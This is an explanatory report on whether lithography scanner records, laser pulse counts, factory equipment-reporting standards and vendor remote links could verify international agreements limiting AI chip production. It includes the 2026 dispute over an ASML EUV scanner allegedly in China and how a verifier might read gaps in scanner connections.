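# Lithography scanner logs as evidence of what a chip factory produces

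## What a scanner does and what a verifier would ask of its records

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers, the thin discs that factories cut into computer chips. Three companies make nearly all the scanners in the world's chip factories: ASML in the Netherlands, and Nikon and Canon in Japan. A scanner keeps a record of each wafer it exposes, including the time, the pattern and the amount of light. Engineers use these records to find faults and tune production.

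Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit, or at least track, the production of chips for artificial intelligence (AI). A state that joined would declare what its factories had produced, and a verifier, which could be another state or an international body, would check the declaration. Scanner records are a natural candidate for this check because no factory makes advanced chips in quantity without passing every wafer through scanners. But the factory owns and runs the scanners, and a factory that wanted to cheat would have a motive to falsify the records. A scanner also does less to a wafer than one might suppose, which affects the records' value as evidence.

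### One wafer, one exposure pass

Factories that make advanced chips use wafers 300 millimetres across and move them in lots, usually of up to 25. When a lot reaches a scanner, each wafer first goes into a neighbouring machine called the track. The track coats the spinning wafer with a film of photoresist, a substance that becomes easier or harder to dissolve where light has struck it. It then bakes the film and passes the wafer to the scanner.

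Next, the scanner aligns the wafer. Its sensors find marks that earlier steps left on the wafer and measure the height of the surface at many points, so that the machine can correct for warping or shifting of a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Engineers judge the result by its overlay, which ASML defines as how accurately two layers of a chip line up. ASML says a defect of a couple of nanometres can make a whole chip useless.

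A reticle, or mask, is a plate that carries the pattern for one exposure pass and an identifier that the scanner reads. Light passes through the reticle, or in some machines reflects off it. Optics then shrink the image, usually by a factor of four, and project it onto the wafer. The scanner prints one field at a time. A field measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres and can hold one large die (the area of a single chip before the factory cuts it out) or many small ones. The reticle and the wafer slide in opposite directions while a narrow slit of light sweeps the pattern across the field. Then the wafer moves along by one field and the sweep repeats. About a hundred full-size fields cover the wafer.

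The scanner follows a recipe that sets the layout of the fields, the focus, the shape of the illumination and the dose for the pattern being printed. Dose is the light energy that reaches each unit of the wafer's area. The wrong dose makes the printed lines too wide or too narrow.

The wafer goes back to the track, which bakes it again and washes it in developer. The developer dissolves the soluble parts of the resist and leaves a stencil. Instruments then check the print. ASML's YieldStar systems, for instance, measure overlay on the production line and send the result back to the scanner for corrections. If the print is poor, the factory strips off the resist and exposes the same layer again, which engineers call rework. If it is good, other machines etch the wafer or implant ions in it through the gaps in the stencil, which makes the pattern permanent. The scanner itself changes only the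 resist, so even a complete and accurate log of its work records only exposures. Whether those exposures led to a chip depends on steps that other machines carry out.

### Why a wafer returns dozens of times

A chip has transistors at the bottom and many levels of wiring above them, and almost every layer needs its own pattern. *AI/ML Algorithms and Applications in VLSI Design and Technology* (2022), a survey of machine learning in chip design, lists oxidation, diffusion, ion implantation, etching and metallization among the manufacturing processes. Lithography transfers the design onto masks and from the masks to the resist, with one mask for each step. An advanced wafer passes through scanners several dozen times during the roughly three months it takes to process.

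How fine a pattern one pass can print depends mostly on the light. The relation is the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML presents as the equation that determines how small a chip's features can be:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the narrowest line the scanner can print in a dense pattern. λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single pass. The most capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners work at a wavelength of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners work at 13.5 nanometres, with an NA of 0.33 in the common models. With k₁ at 0.3 for both, the DUV machine prints lines about 43 nanometres wide and the EUV machine prints lines about 12 nanometres wide.

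A factory can print features finer than the DUV limit by multi-patterning. It splits one layer between two or more reticles and exposes the wafer once for each, so that the lines from one pass fall in the gaps between the lines from another. The extra passes take time and add overlay errors, but Chinese factories make their most advanced chips this way because export controls prevent them from buying EUV scanners. Even factories that own EUV scanners tend to keep them for the finest layers and use DUV for the rest, so the history of one chip is spread across the records of many scanners of both kinds. Two factories can also make similar chips with quite different numbers of passes.

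Chipmakers sell the finished chips under the name of a process node, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The name refers to a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer corresponds to any length on the chip. At the end of manufacturing, the factory tests the dies, and the share that work is the yield. Scanner records contain neither the node name nor the yield.

### Three questions for the records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes verification as an exchange between a Prover, who tries to demonstrate compliance (perhaps falsely), and a Verifier. The Verifier has to check that declarations are both correct and complete, because a Prover can cheat by misdescribing an activity or by leaving one out. The framework deals with the use of AI chips in data centres, but the same distinction applies to the factories that make the chips. For a scanner, the Verifier would need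 to know whether the machine is running, how many wafers it exposed, and what those wafers were.

What a verifier needs to learn from the logs depends on what the state has promised. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) catalogues possible interventions, including the verifiable shutdown of particular factories, a cap on the number of chips, and a rule that factories make only authorized designs.

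Verifying a shutdown requires the least information from the records. The verifier only has to know whether the scanners are running, and any production exposure after the agreed date is a breach. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests satellite imagery and electricity monitoring, which may well be enough when a whole factory has shut down. Scanner records would be more useful in a partial shutdown. If a factory idled its EUV scanners but kept making older chips in the same building, an outside observer would detect little change.

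A verifier checking a cap on output would need to count chips, but a scanner counts exposures. To convert exposures to chips, the verifier needs the number of passes per wafer, the number of dies per wafer and the yield, and the scanner's records supply only part of that.

A rule about chip designs is even harder to verify. The same scanner may print AI processors in the morning and phone chips in the afternoon. It reads the reticle's identifier and loads the matching recipe, but the factory chose both the identifier and the recipe name, and the scanner does not interpret the circuit it prints.

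All of this assumes that the verifier gets the records. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, distinguish unilateral techniques such as satellite imagery, which a state can use without the other side's cooperation, from cooperative ones that need its active participation. Scanner records are cooperative evidence unless the verifier obtains them by espionage. They also cover only the scanners that the verifier knows about, so perfect records from forty declared machines can't rule out a forty-first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest check, because a rational cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely.

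### What proposed agreements ask of chip factories

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts AI training and keeps AI chips in monitored facilities. Under Article VI, a technical body coordinates monitoring of every plant that makes AI chips or might be making them. Monitoring starts with the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast stacked memory that AI processors depend on) and continues through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips are in a declared data centre. Where monitoring is not feasible, production stops. The coalition's Executive Council may also cap annual output, so that no state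 can stockpile chips and then withdraw. The article leaves the monitoring methods and the definition of an AI chip to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

Scher and colleagues think the job is feasible because so few factories are involved. By their figures, TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in AI chips. Most AI chips come from versions of its 5 nm node, which probably only two or three plants support. They also argue that AI chips are easy to tell from others by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. That is true of finished products, but it helps less at the scanner, because the memory is added in packaging, after the scanners have printed the processor's circuits. The treaty's own commentary also acknowledges that a chip's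 function is hard to discern from outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a missile plant and X-ray some of them, but they could learn much less from a crate of chips.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors use a factory's floor area, or the number of lithography machines in it, to bound the number of chips it could make. Inspectors might also take sample chips partway through production to check for any features that an agreement required. Counting machines is easy and hard to dispute, but it gives only an upper limit, because a factory has the same number of scanners whether it runs at half or full capacity. Wasil and colleagues add that once inspectors had found EUV machines, they could tell fairly easily what kinds of chips a site can produce.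 The absence of EUV machines is weaker evidence, since a site with only DUV machines may still make advanced chips by multi-patterning. Records of how the scanners were used would bring the estimate closer to what the factory actually made. The paper calls for logs only from AI chips in data centres, which would record their own activity, and it lists "doctoring logs" as a way to defeat data-centre inspections.

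An older work, Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), comes closest to discussing scanner records. It says a state could make AI chips in secret by under-reporting the output of declared chip-making machines, hiding extra machines in a declared factory, or building an undeclared factory. To detect under-reporting, Baker suggests monitoring the factory's purchases, continuously monitoring what leaves the site, and using "in-line instrumentation" on the machines or their power systems to measure production levels. Inspections, including checks of the building's layout for secret rooms, would help find hidden machines, while intelligence work and monitoring of suppliers' sales would help find hidden factories. Inspectors could compare what they find with accountancy reports on both chips and machines.

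An exposure log comes from the machine itself, whereas in-line instrumentation is added to it. A verifier could supply and seal its own sensor, which makes the sensor easier to trust, but a simple production counter would record far less detail about what the machine had printed. Baker estimates that a combination of measures including the instrumentation could apparently give at least a 90 percent chance of detecting each attempted violation. Because the scheme contains no design for the instrument, that figure is a judgement about overlapping safeguards, not a test result. Baker offers the whole arrangement as an illustration, not a policy suggestion.

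Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose putting inspectors and cameras in chip factories, interviewing staff, auditing inventories and checking that each plant has the capacity it claims. They think this is highly feasible in under a year. They also propose using custody documents and tracking major items such as EUV machines to follow production through the supply chain, but leave the details to future work.

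Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, tabulated the measures in eight proposals. Six include tracking of chip production. Only three, by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, include factory inspections. The tables list the MIRI treaty under production tracking but not inspections, which fits the treaty's text, since it requires monitoring but leaves the methods to be decided later. The tables have no category for records from manufacturing equipment, though their categories are broad enough that a brief mention could have been counted under another one. They also find that the proposals focus more on controlling chips already being monitored than on preventing new chips from escaping monitoring.

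Scanner logs are not an established proposal. They are not specified in the factory provisions of Scher and colleagues, Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, Baker, or *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. The most likely reason is that these works were written to show that verification is possible at all, and cover the factory as one item on a long list.

Arms control offers a precedent for handing over a machine's own data. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, required the United States and the Soviet Union to share almost all the telemetry (data a machine sends to another system) from missile flight tests. Each side also had to provide any playback equipment and format information the other needed to interpret it. Scher and colleagues cite this as a model for monitoring how data centres use AI chips. The model would suit scanners too, because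 their raw logs mean little without the manufacturer's formats. For factories, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) calls for neutral third-party verifiers and ways to share data while protecting secrets, although it deals mainly with tampering with the chips rather than how many are made.

Factories already collect this kind of data. Alan Weber of the software vendor Cimetrix told SEMI, the trade association of the chip-equipment industry, that factories first analysed their data by lot, then by wafer, and in lithography now analyse it by individual shot or die.

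## Which records a scanner makes and who receives them

In one pass over a lot of 25 wafers, with about a hundred fields on each, a DUV scanner makes about 2,500 separate exposures. A modern scanner finishes in less than ten minutes. By then, the scanner, the track, the laser that supplies the light and the factory host all hold data about the lot. The factory host is the set of computers that send scanners their jobs and collect their reports. Some of the data may also go to the vendor, which built and services the scanner. A verifier would want to know what each copy contains and who could withhold or change it.

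### What the scanner and the laser record

At the start of a job, the factory host gives the scanner the lot identifier, the list of wafers, the recipe name and the reticle identifier. The scanner fetches the reticle from its internal store and reads the code on it to confirm it is the right one. The scanner generally identifies wafers by the host's list and the order in which they arrive from the track, rather than by the serial number scribed near each wafer's edge. The lot, wafer and recipe names in the scanner's files are therefore whatever the factory supplied.

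The scanner's measurements come from the wafers themselves. It stores the alignment readings and height map that it takes before each exposure. In *Categorical based feature modeling on a zero inflated performance measure*, Berghuis (2017) studied levelling, which keeps the wafer in focus, on ASML's NXT scanners. During the exposure, the scanner logs the dose and focus for each field, along with small errors in the movement of the wafer and the reticle. For this lot, it records 25 sets of alignment data, 25 height maps and about 2,500 entries for dose and focus.

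Alignment data covers every wafer, whereas factories measure the finished overlay on only some of them. According to Digital Engineering 24/7, ASML's TWINSCAN machines measure one wafer while exposing another, so measuring the alignment marks can't take longer than exposing the previous wafer. Measuring overlay requires many more marks, and a factory can't do it for every wafer, so ASML wrote software that estimates each wafer's overlay from its alignment data. An engineer would prefer the direct overlay measurement, but the alignment data is better for a verifier counting wafers because it has an entry for all 25 wafers in a lot.

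The scanner also writes an event log, a list of messages about what its parts are doing and what has gone wrong. *Feature Selection for Fault Detection and Prediction based on Event Log Analysis* (Li and van Leeuwen, 2022) describes a lithography machine's log in which each message has a machine number, an event code, a severity level, a description and a time. One machine can have thousands of different codes and can produce millions of messages in a fairly short period of operation.

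Li and van Leeuwen used such logs to look for faults in the robots that carry wafers between the track and the scanner. Their twelve datasets came from similar machines, and each contained 23,000 to 107,000 messages and 215 to 437 kinds of event. They counted how often each event code appeared per day, then looked for codes whose counts were unusual on or before days when the robots' position sensors gave unusual readings. A standard anomaly detector found the fault in 11 of the 12 cases when given the 40 most relevant codes, but in only 5 when given all of them. Most of an event log is irrelevant to any particular purpose, so somebody would have to tell a verifier which codes mark a completed exposure, and the vendor is best placed to do so. The robots' sensor data is a poor substitute because, although the robots handle every wafer, the sensors may take several readings on one day and then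 none for weeks.

The laser provides another record. Advanced DUV scanners take their light from an excimer laser, which stands in its own cabinet and usually comes from Cymer, an American subsidiary of ASML, or Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. The laser fires very short pulses when the scanner signals it to. If it fires 6,000 times a second and the slit of light takes a twentieth of a second to sweep one field, each field takes 300 pulses, a wafer of 100 fields takes 30,000, and a lot of 25 wafers takes 750,000.

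These pulses come in bursts, and equipment attached to the laser can use the bursts to detect where one field or wafer ends and the next begins. Moriya describes a Gigaphoton monitor that identifies the start and end of each wafer and shot from the scanner's firing signals, stores its beam measurements in sequence, sorts them by wafer or shot, and sends them to the factory's fault-detection system. Factories can add it to Gigaphoton lasers they already own. Cymer's comparable product, SmartPulse, lets chipmakers track the main properties of the light in real time and field by field, according to EEJournal (2015). Cacouris reports that most chipmakers use light-source data from SmartPulse and two other Cymer tools.

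A monitor like Gigaphoton's would record the lot's 25 wafers and about 2,500 shots separately from the scanner's software. The record would still depend on the scanner's firing signals, which show timing but not the reticle's pattern. However, a factory that wanted to erase its record of the lot would have to remove it from the laser's data as well as the scanner's.

### What the factory host receives

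A chip factory has machines from dozens of suppliers, and they all have to report to the same host computer. Porsche Consulting's *From Hype to Impact*, a white paper produced with SEMI, mentions more than 2,700 systems in Intel's factories. SEMI publishes standards that give the machines a common format for communicating with the host.

Most factories use two standards, together called SECS/GEM. SECS (SEMI Equipment Communications Standard) defines the format of the messages, and GEM (Generic Equipment Model) defines what a machine must be able to do with them. Under GEM, a factory chooses which events its machines report and what data each report includes. When the scanner starts a job, finishes a wafer or raises an alarm, it sends the corresponding message. The factory's host computer can also use GEM to send commands and to copy recipes to or from the machine.

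Each factory sets up its own reports, so two factories with identical scanners can have different records. One might include the reticle identifier and average dose in every wafer's report, while the other might include little more than start and end times. A treaty that required factories to hand over "the host's scanner data" would therefore have to specify which events and fields the reports must include. GEM lets a machine store messages while its link to the host is down and send them later, so a gap in the host's data need not be permanent.

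Factories that use 300 mm wafers also follow a further group of standards, several of which generate reports about the example lot. The wafers travel in a sealed carrier with 25 slots. Under the carrier management standard, SEMI E87, the machine that receives the carrier reports the carrier's identifier and which slots contain wafers. Where a scanner and a track work as a linked pair, that machine is normally the track. The host therefore usually gets its count of arriving wafers from a machine made by a different company than the scanner's, most often Tokyo Electron in Japan.

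Each wafer then has its own history under the substrate tracking standard, SEMI E90 (a substrate here is a wafer). The machine reports where the wafer is and whether it still needs processing, is in process or has finished. It can also report that it rejected the wafer or stopped partway through. A wafer changes processing state at least twice in a normal pass, so each machine that supports the standard sends 50 or more such reports for the lot. Two more standards, E40 and E94, govern the jobs and tie a group of wafers to a recipe. These job records are the host's most direct evidence of what the factory was making.

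A scanner that follows SEMI E116, the standard for equipment performance tracking, records whether it and each of its main modules are idle, busy or blocked. At every change, it reports how long the previous state lasted and what kind of task is involved, such as processing or maintenance. The task type matters in a partial shutdown, because a scanner can be busy for a week while engineers calibrate it, without exposing any production wafers.

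Newer machines also have a high-volume interface, which SEMI calls Equipment Data Acquisition (EDA) and engineers often call Interface A. GEM developed around a single host that both controls the machine and collects its data. EDA only collects data, and several programs can use it at once. Each program submits a plan that lists the readings it wants and how often it wants them, which can be many times a second. The machine also supplies a structured description of all the data it can provide. In principle, a verifier's software could be one of these programs, with its own plan and no ability to interfere with production. The factory would still manage the permissions, and many machines would be too old to support EDA. Porsche Consulting notes that legacy equipment limits real-time data exchange.

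The host passes what it receives to other systems, including the manufacturing execution system, which assigns each lot to its next machine and keeps the lot's history. Chipmakers need that history to trace the cause when a chip fails in a customer's product, so they usually keep it for years. Raw sensor readings take up far more space and are generally deleted sooner, as are the files on the scanner itself. Engineers also combine data from different machines. For example, ASML describes how chipmakers use sensor data from inside the scanner together with results from ASML's separate measuring systems. By the lot's next exposure pass, its history is therefore stored in several databases, all of which belong to the factory.

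### What reaches the vendor

ASML has its own link into its customers' factories, a system called secureWISE. The company has used it since 2005, and it supports all ASML equipment (Reback and Gerhardt, 2025, *Equipment and Fab Integration Solutions*). Eduard Gerhardt, a system engineer at ASML, described the link in December 2025 at a conference held by the software company PDF Solutions.

PDF Solutions sells secureWISE as a neutral channel between factories and the companies that supply their machines. The company's *secureWISE Balancing Security and Access in Semiconductor Manufacturing* describes how an engineer at ASML reaches a scanner. The engineer connects to ServiceNet, a private network open only to subscribers, then goes through an encrypted tunnel to a secureWISE server inside the factory, which connects to the scanner. The server checks the engineer's identity and permissions,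 logs each action with a time, and scans all files for viruses, both outgoing equipment logs and incoming software updates. A second layer of encryption protects the data from end to end.

Data about the example lot could leave the factory by several of the channels Gerhardt listed. The most routine is file download. ASML can fetch files on request, or a scheduler can collect them automatically, either centrally or locally. Engineers and monitoring programs can also reach the scanner through a web connection, which ASML uses for automated performance monitoring. An engineer can view the scanner's screen remotely, but can take control only if the operator in the factory approves. Another channel carries authorized commands to the equipment. Gerhardt said lithography equipment needs performance monitoring around the clock and the volume of machine data had tripled in ten years.

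The presentation names these channels but does not list the fields sent through them or state how long ASML keeps the files. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Visual Analysis of equipment failure patterns at ASML*, a description of a student project, says that ASML collects event logs from thousands of machines in the field. ASML's software diagnoses failures in close to real time and can often recommend a repair. The company also maintains a database of these failures, each with standardized symptoms from the logs. ASML (2026) describes similar work on a larger scale, with AI tools that search error logs and service records for the cause of a fault. In early pilots, the tools identified certain errors more than 70 percent faster than before.

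Some of ASML's data is more closely related to production. The company's performance-monitoring software can identify what ASML calls "potential productivity deficiencies" in a customer's factory, which would be hard to do without data on how fast the scanners work. In *Improving Wafer Table Swap Classification in Lithography Systems*, Nijenhuis (2025) used ASML's productivity data of this kind to try to detect when a wafer table had been replaced in a customer's factory. The wafer table holds the wafer during exposure and eventually wears out. The thesis had only 64 confirmed replacements to learn from, and the rest of the data was unlabelled, so any other stretch might or might not contain one. ASML can evidently have detailed performance data about a scanner and still have to infer what work was done on it.

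Even determining whether a scanner was running may require interpretation. Zero G Talent's *Data Science Internship*, a repost of an ASML job advertisement, describes a model that estimates each machine's state and a later process that corrects those estimates. The intern was to predict the corrected states from event logs, the machine's tasks and, where available, logbooks. A job advertisement is weak evidence, but this one suggests that the model's first estimate is sometimes wrong.

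It is fairly certain that ASML routinely receives event logs and performance data from scanners with a working connection. It is much less clear whether it also routinely receives reticle identifiers, recipe names or the full maps of dose and height, and ASML does not appear to publish a list of what it receives. Some of this information could reach the company incidentally. Li and van Leeuwen note that the descriptions in event messages can contain parameters, and a parameter might be a recipe name. An engineer who views the scanner's screen will also see whatever the operator sees. But the factory can restrict what each outside user may do, and chipmakers have strong reasons to keep their recipes secret. A verifier should therefore assume that ASML's copy of the records is good evidence of scanner activity but not of what the factory made.

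The connection also leaves records. PDF Solutions' *Business Management Portal* (2025) describes a service that shows equipment makers current activity across all the machines they have connected. A more expensive version adds a history of users, sessions, remote viewing and operation, file transfers and the amount of data used. If ASML's scheduler fetched a log file an hour after the example lot left the scanner, this history could show that the transfer happened and when, even if nobody had kept the file. The history would not contain information about the wafers. But a verifier could request it from the company that runs the relay, which is neither the factory nor the scanner's vendor.

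PDF Solutions' *secureWISE Data Sheet* claims that the secureWISE network covers nearly all 300 mm production factories and more than 50 equipment makers. SEMI's *secureWISE, LLC*, a directory entry from when the company Telit owned the platform, puts the share of 300 mm factories at over 90 percent. Both factory figures come from the seller, and they don't measure how many scanners are connected, since a factory could be on the network for its etching machines but not its scanners.

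The other makers have remote services too. In 2022 Canon introduced Lithography Plus, which gathers operating data from its scanners to support maintenance. Gigaphoton (2015) announced REDeeM Cloud, a remote monitoring system for its lasers that outside partners could build on. Canon and Nikon may not receive the same data as ASML, so a treaty that covered all three would have to settle the data fields with each of them. ASML matters most for AI chips because it is the only company that sells EUV scanners and it dominates the market for the most capable DUV machines.

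European law may give chipmakers a right to the vendor's copy of scanner logs. ACM's *Data sharing guidelines*, the Dutch market regulator's preliminary guidance on the EU's Data Act, start from the premise that users should control the data that connected products collect. Connected products include any device that can send data over the internet or a cable, so a scanner appears to qualify. According to Mondaq's *EU Data Act*, the duty to share covers raw and lightly processed data that is readily available, along with the information needed to interpret it, but not highly enriched data. A chipmaker in the EU could therefore probably obtain its scanners' raw logs from ASML, but not ASML's diagnoses. This would help a verifier only if a treaty obliged the chipmaker to use its right. Most advanced factories are also outside the EU.

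### Pulse counts that chipmakers already pay for

Some chipmakers already pay for maintenance based on a count from their lithography equipment. Under OnPulse, Cymer's contract for its light sources, the payment depends on the number of pulses counted from each light source, and ASML sends an invoice every month (ASML, 2025). Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse LaserLife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources* describes a contract with round-the-clock remote monitoring and running costs that rise and fall with the number of wafers a factory produces. EEJournal also reported that OnPulse costs scale directly with wafer production.

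This is a useful precedent because the two sides have opposite interests and have still accepted the pulse count as a basis for payment. A chipmaker would pay less if the count were too low, so ASML has good reason to make undercounting difficult. ASML would earn more if the count were too high, but the chipmaker can check the invoice against its own production records. A factory that hid production from a verifier would also have to deceive ASML, because otherwise it would be billed for the hidden pulses and they would appear in ASML's accounts.

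The precedent is limited because a commercial contract only has to deter cheating that would save the chipmaker some maintenance costs, while a state that wanted to conceal AI chips might accept far greater expense. It could also cancel the contract and maintain the lasers itself. The monthly total is also very coarse. If the scanner in the example exposed 4,000 wafers a day, its laser would fire about 3.6 billion times a month, and the lot of 25 would account for roughly one pulse in 4,800. An invoice might show that a supposedly idle scanner had run for a week, but not that it had exposed a few extra lots. The invoice also doesn't identify the reticle in the machine, and the laser fires during calibration as well as production.

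ASML also doesn't charge for all its services this way. Its other service contracts typically have a fixed price, and any variable price depends on how well the system performs. The annual report does, however, attribute part of the growth in service and upgrade sales in 2025 to certain customers using their lithography machines more heavily. Cymer developed OnPulse for DUV lasers, and EUV scanners have a different kind of light source. But most of the machines ASML sells are still DUV. In 2025 it sold 131 immersion scanners, the most capable DUV type, and 48 EUV scanners.

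### Where each record ends up

The table lists the records the example lot produces and which of a verifier's questions each can help answer: whether the scanner was running, how many wafers it exposed, and what they were. Exact retention periods are rarely public. A treaty would have to set them in advance, because otherwise the factory might already have legitimately deleted last year's height maps when a verifier asked for them.

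| Record | Who holds it | How long | Which question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot and wafer identifiers | Scanner, track, factory host | Usually years in the lot history; less on the machines | How many |
| Reticle identifier and recipe name | Scanner, factory host; ASML's routine access is unclear | Usually years in the lot history | What they were, if the names are honest |
| Dose, focus and height maps | Scanner; factory systems that collect them | No public figure; probably shorter than the lot history | How many; some clues to what they were |
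| Alignment measurements | Scanner; factory systems that collect them | No public figure | How many, since every wafer has an entry |
| Event and error logs | Scanner; ASML, for connected machines | No public figure; ASML keeps a database of failures | Whether running; how many, with the vendor's help |
| Carrier and wafer tracking reports (E87, E90) | Factory host | Usually years in the lot history | How many |
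| Job records (E40, E94) | Factory host | Usually years in the lot history | How many; what they were, if the names are honest |
| Equipment performance reports (E116) | Factory host | No public figure | Whether running |
| Light-source data by wafer and shot | Laser monitor, factory's fault-detection system | No public figure | Whether running; how many |
| Monthly pulse totals under OnPulse | ASML and the chipmaker | As long as each keeps its invoices, typically several years | Whether running; how many, very roughly |
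| secureWISE session and transfer history | Server in the factory; equipment makers that buy the enhanced portal | No public figure | Whether running, indirectly |

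## What a live or lost connection shows

Scanner telemetry has served as evidence between governments in one public case. In the spring of 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's senior managers that one of the company's EUV machines might be in China, where ASML has never had permission to sell them. After a meeting in April, ASML gave American officials a document titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". Bloomberg saw the document, and TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) summarizes it. The document lists 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned ones, none of them in China. It also states that ASML can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior ..." among the machines, and that customers can't move one without ASML's help.

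### What ASML's evidence could establish

ASML's argument starts with an inventory of its EUV scanners, which no other company sells. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, ASML told American officials that it knew the exact location of all 340 it had produced, which matches the sum of 314 and 26. If all 340 are outside China, there is no other ASML EUV scanner that could be there.

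A live connection supports the inventory because an EUV scanner is hard to move. It weighs 180 tonnes and travels in several aircraft, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, and engineers have to take it apart and rebuild it at the other end. A scanner that has reported from the same factory every day for a year has almost certainly not moved. Such reports are strong evidence for the 314 machines in use, provided the data really comes from them.

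Connection data doesn't help with the 26 decommissioned machines, which presumably send nothing. ASML has to rely on its records of where they went and on the difficulty of moving them. A government that doubted the document could reasonably start by visiting these machines.

Visiting a random sample of the whole fleet would be much less useful. If one of the 340 entries on ASML's list were false, inspectors who visited 20 machines at random would have about a 6 percent chance of finding it. They would need to visit 306 to have a 90 percent chance. But only a handful of companies have EUV machines in their factories, so inspectors could probably see all the machines.

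Even a perfect inventory of complete machines would leave out components such as spare mirrors and transport frames, which have no data connection to monitor. American officials told Bloomberg that ASML had exported equipment for transporting EUV machines, and other parts, to China. ASML denies this and says that its own engineers handle the components it ships. The Economist found that many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had been shipped, but that some thought related components could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties.

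A scanner that ASML did not build would not appear in its data either. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers in China had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year and were testing it in Shenzhen, but that it had not made working chips. The Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028, while most of the experts cited by The Economist thought a fully functional machine could be a decade away. Under a treaty, a state with a working domestic scanner could leave every ASML machine connected and use its own scanner for secret production.

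The evidence also depends on ASML's honesty. The published accounts describe a summary that ASML wrote, not the connection records behind it. ASML has a commercial interest in what it reports, since DUV-related exports to China brought in about a third of its revenue in 2025. Several American officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they did not think the company was acting in good faith. No sign of deception has become public, but a verifier could not ask a rival state to accept a company's summary of its own data.

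### How the governments responded

The document did not persuade the Americans who doubted ASML. They published no evidence of their own and cited the sensitivity of the information when Bloomberg asked for it. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) notes that the United States had aired similar suspicions before without producing evidence. Some people briefed by officials told The Economist that the claim was "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

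*ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri) reports that ASML repeated its denial to Reuters and extended it to any component, module or equipment specially designed for an EUV machine. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said on 2 July that his government was not investigating the allegation but would if there were something to investigate. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) found scepticism and even ridicule among industry observers.

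In public, neither side has let the other test its evidence. A treaty could avoid this by giving the verifier a right to the connection records and letting a state that suspects a violation ask for a visit without revealing its intelligence sources. The dispute was also simpler than those a production treaty would cause, because ASML had to show only where its machines were, and a verifier would also need to know what they had been doing.

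### Reading a silence

ASML says it can detect a lost connection, which is easy to believe because any system that receives regular data can detect when the data stops. Finding the cause is harder. The table lists likely causes and the signs a verifier could look for.

| Cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Fault in the factory's network or in the relay to the vendor | Neighbouring machines go silent too; the scanner's own log has no gap; the stored data arrives later |
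| Planned maintenance or a power shutdown | Notice beforehand; service records; almost no electricity use or laser pulses beyond what the work needs |
| The factory's security staff blocked the link | A dated change to the network rules, often for several suppliers at once |
| The service contract ended or a government banned servicing | Many of one vendor's machines go silent at about the same date |
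| Sale, relocation or retirement | Transport records; the vendor's staff took part; the machine is at its new address |
| Hidden production | Electricity, laser pulses or deliveries of blank wafers exceed what the declared work needs; records for the gap are missing |
| Diversion of the machine or its parts | An inspector finds an empty floor or an incomplete machine |

A factory could fake several of the innocent causes of a lost connection, for example by unplugging a network switch and reporting a fault, or by announcing maintenance that never takes place. The most useful signs are therefore physical ones from outside the scanner's software, such as electricity use and the laser's pulse count. These can show whether a disconnected scanner was working, but not whether the work was illegal, because a scanner normally keeps running its ordinary jobs when its link breaks.

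Harmless gaps in the connection will also be far more common than gaps meant to hide production. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty covers 300 scanners and that each loses its connection twice a year for harmless reasons, or 600 gaps in total. If one factory also cuts a link once that year to hide production, only 1 of the 601 gaps is a violation. A verifier who treated every gap as a violation would soon lose credibility.

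When the link returns, the verifier can greatly narrow down which gaps are suspicious by asking for the scanner's stored records of the missing period. Suppose the records are incomplete after 2 percent of harmless gaps and 80 percent of gaps that hide a violation. The verifier would then have about 12 harmless gaps to investigate each year, and an 80 percent chance of also investigating the one that hid a violation. Thirteen visits a year is a realistic workload. Forged records would pass this test, so the verifier also needs to check that the records are genuine.

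The length of a gap in a scanner's connection is a poor guide to its importance. A lot of 25 wafers spends less than ten minutes in a scanner on each pass. If its wafers need 50 passes, the factory could hide the whole lot with 50 short gaps, spread over three months and many scanners, that total about eight hours. A rule that ignored gaps shorter than an hour would allow this. A verifier should ask for the missing records after even a short gap, and should add up the disconnected time for each factory as well as each scanner.

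### Why chipmakers cut or filter their links

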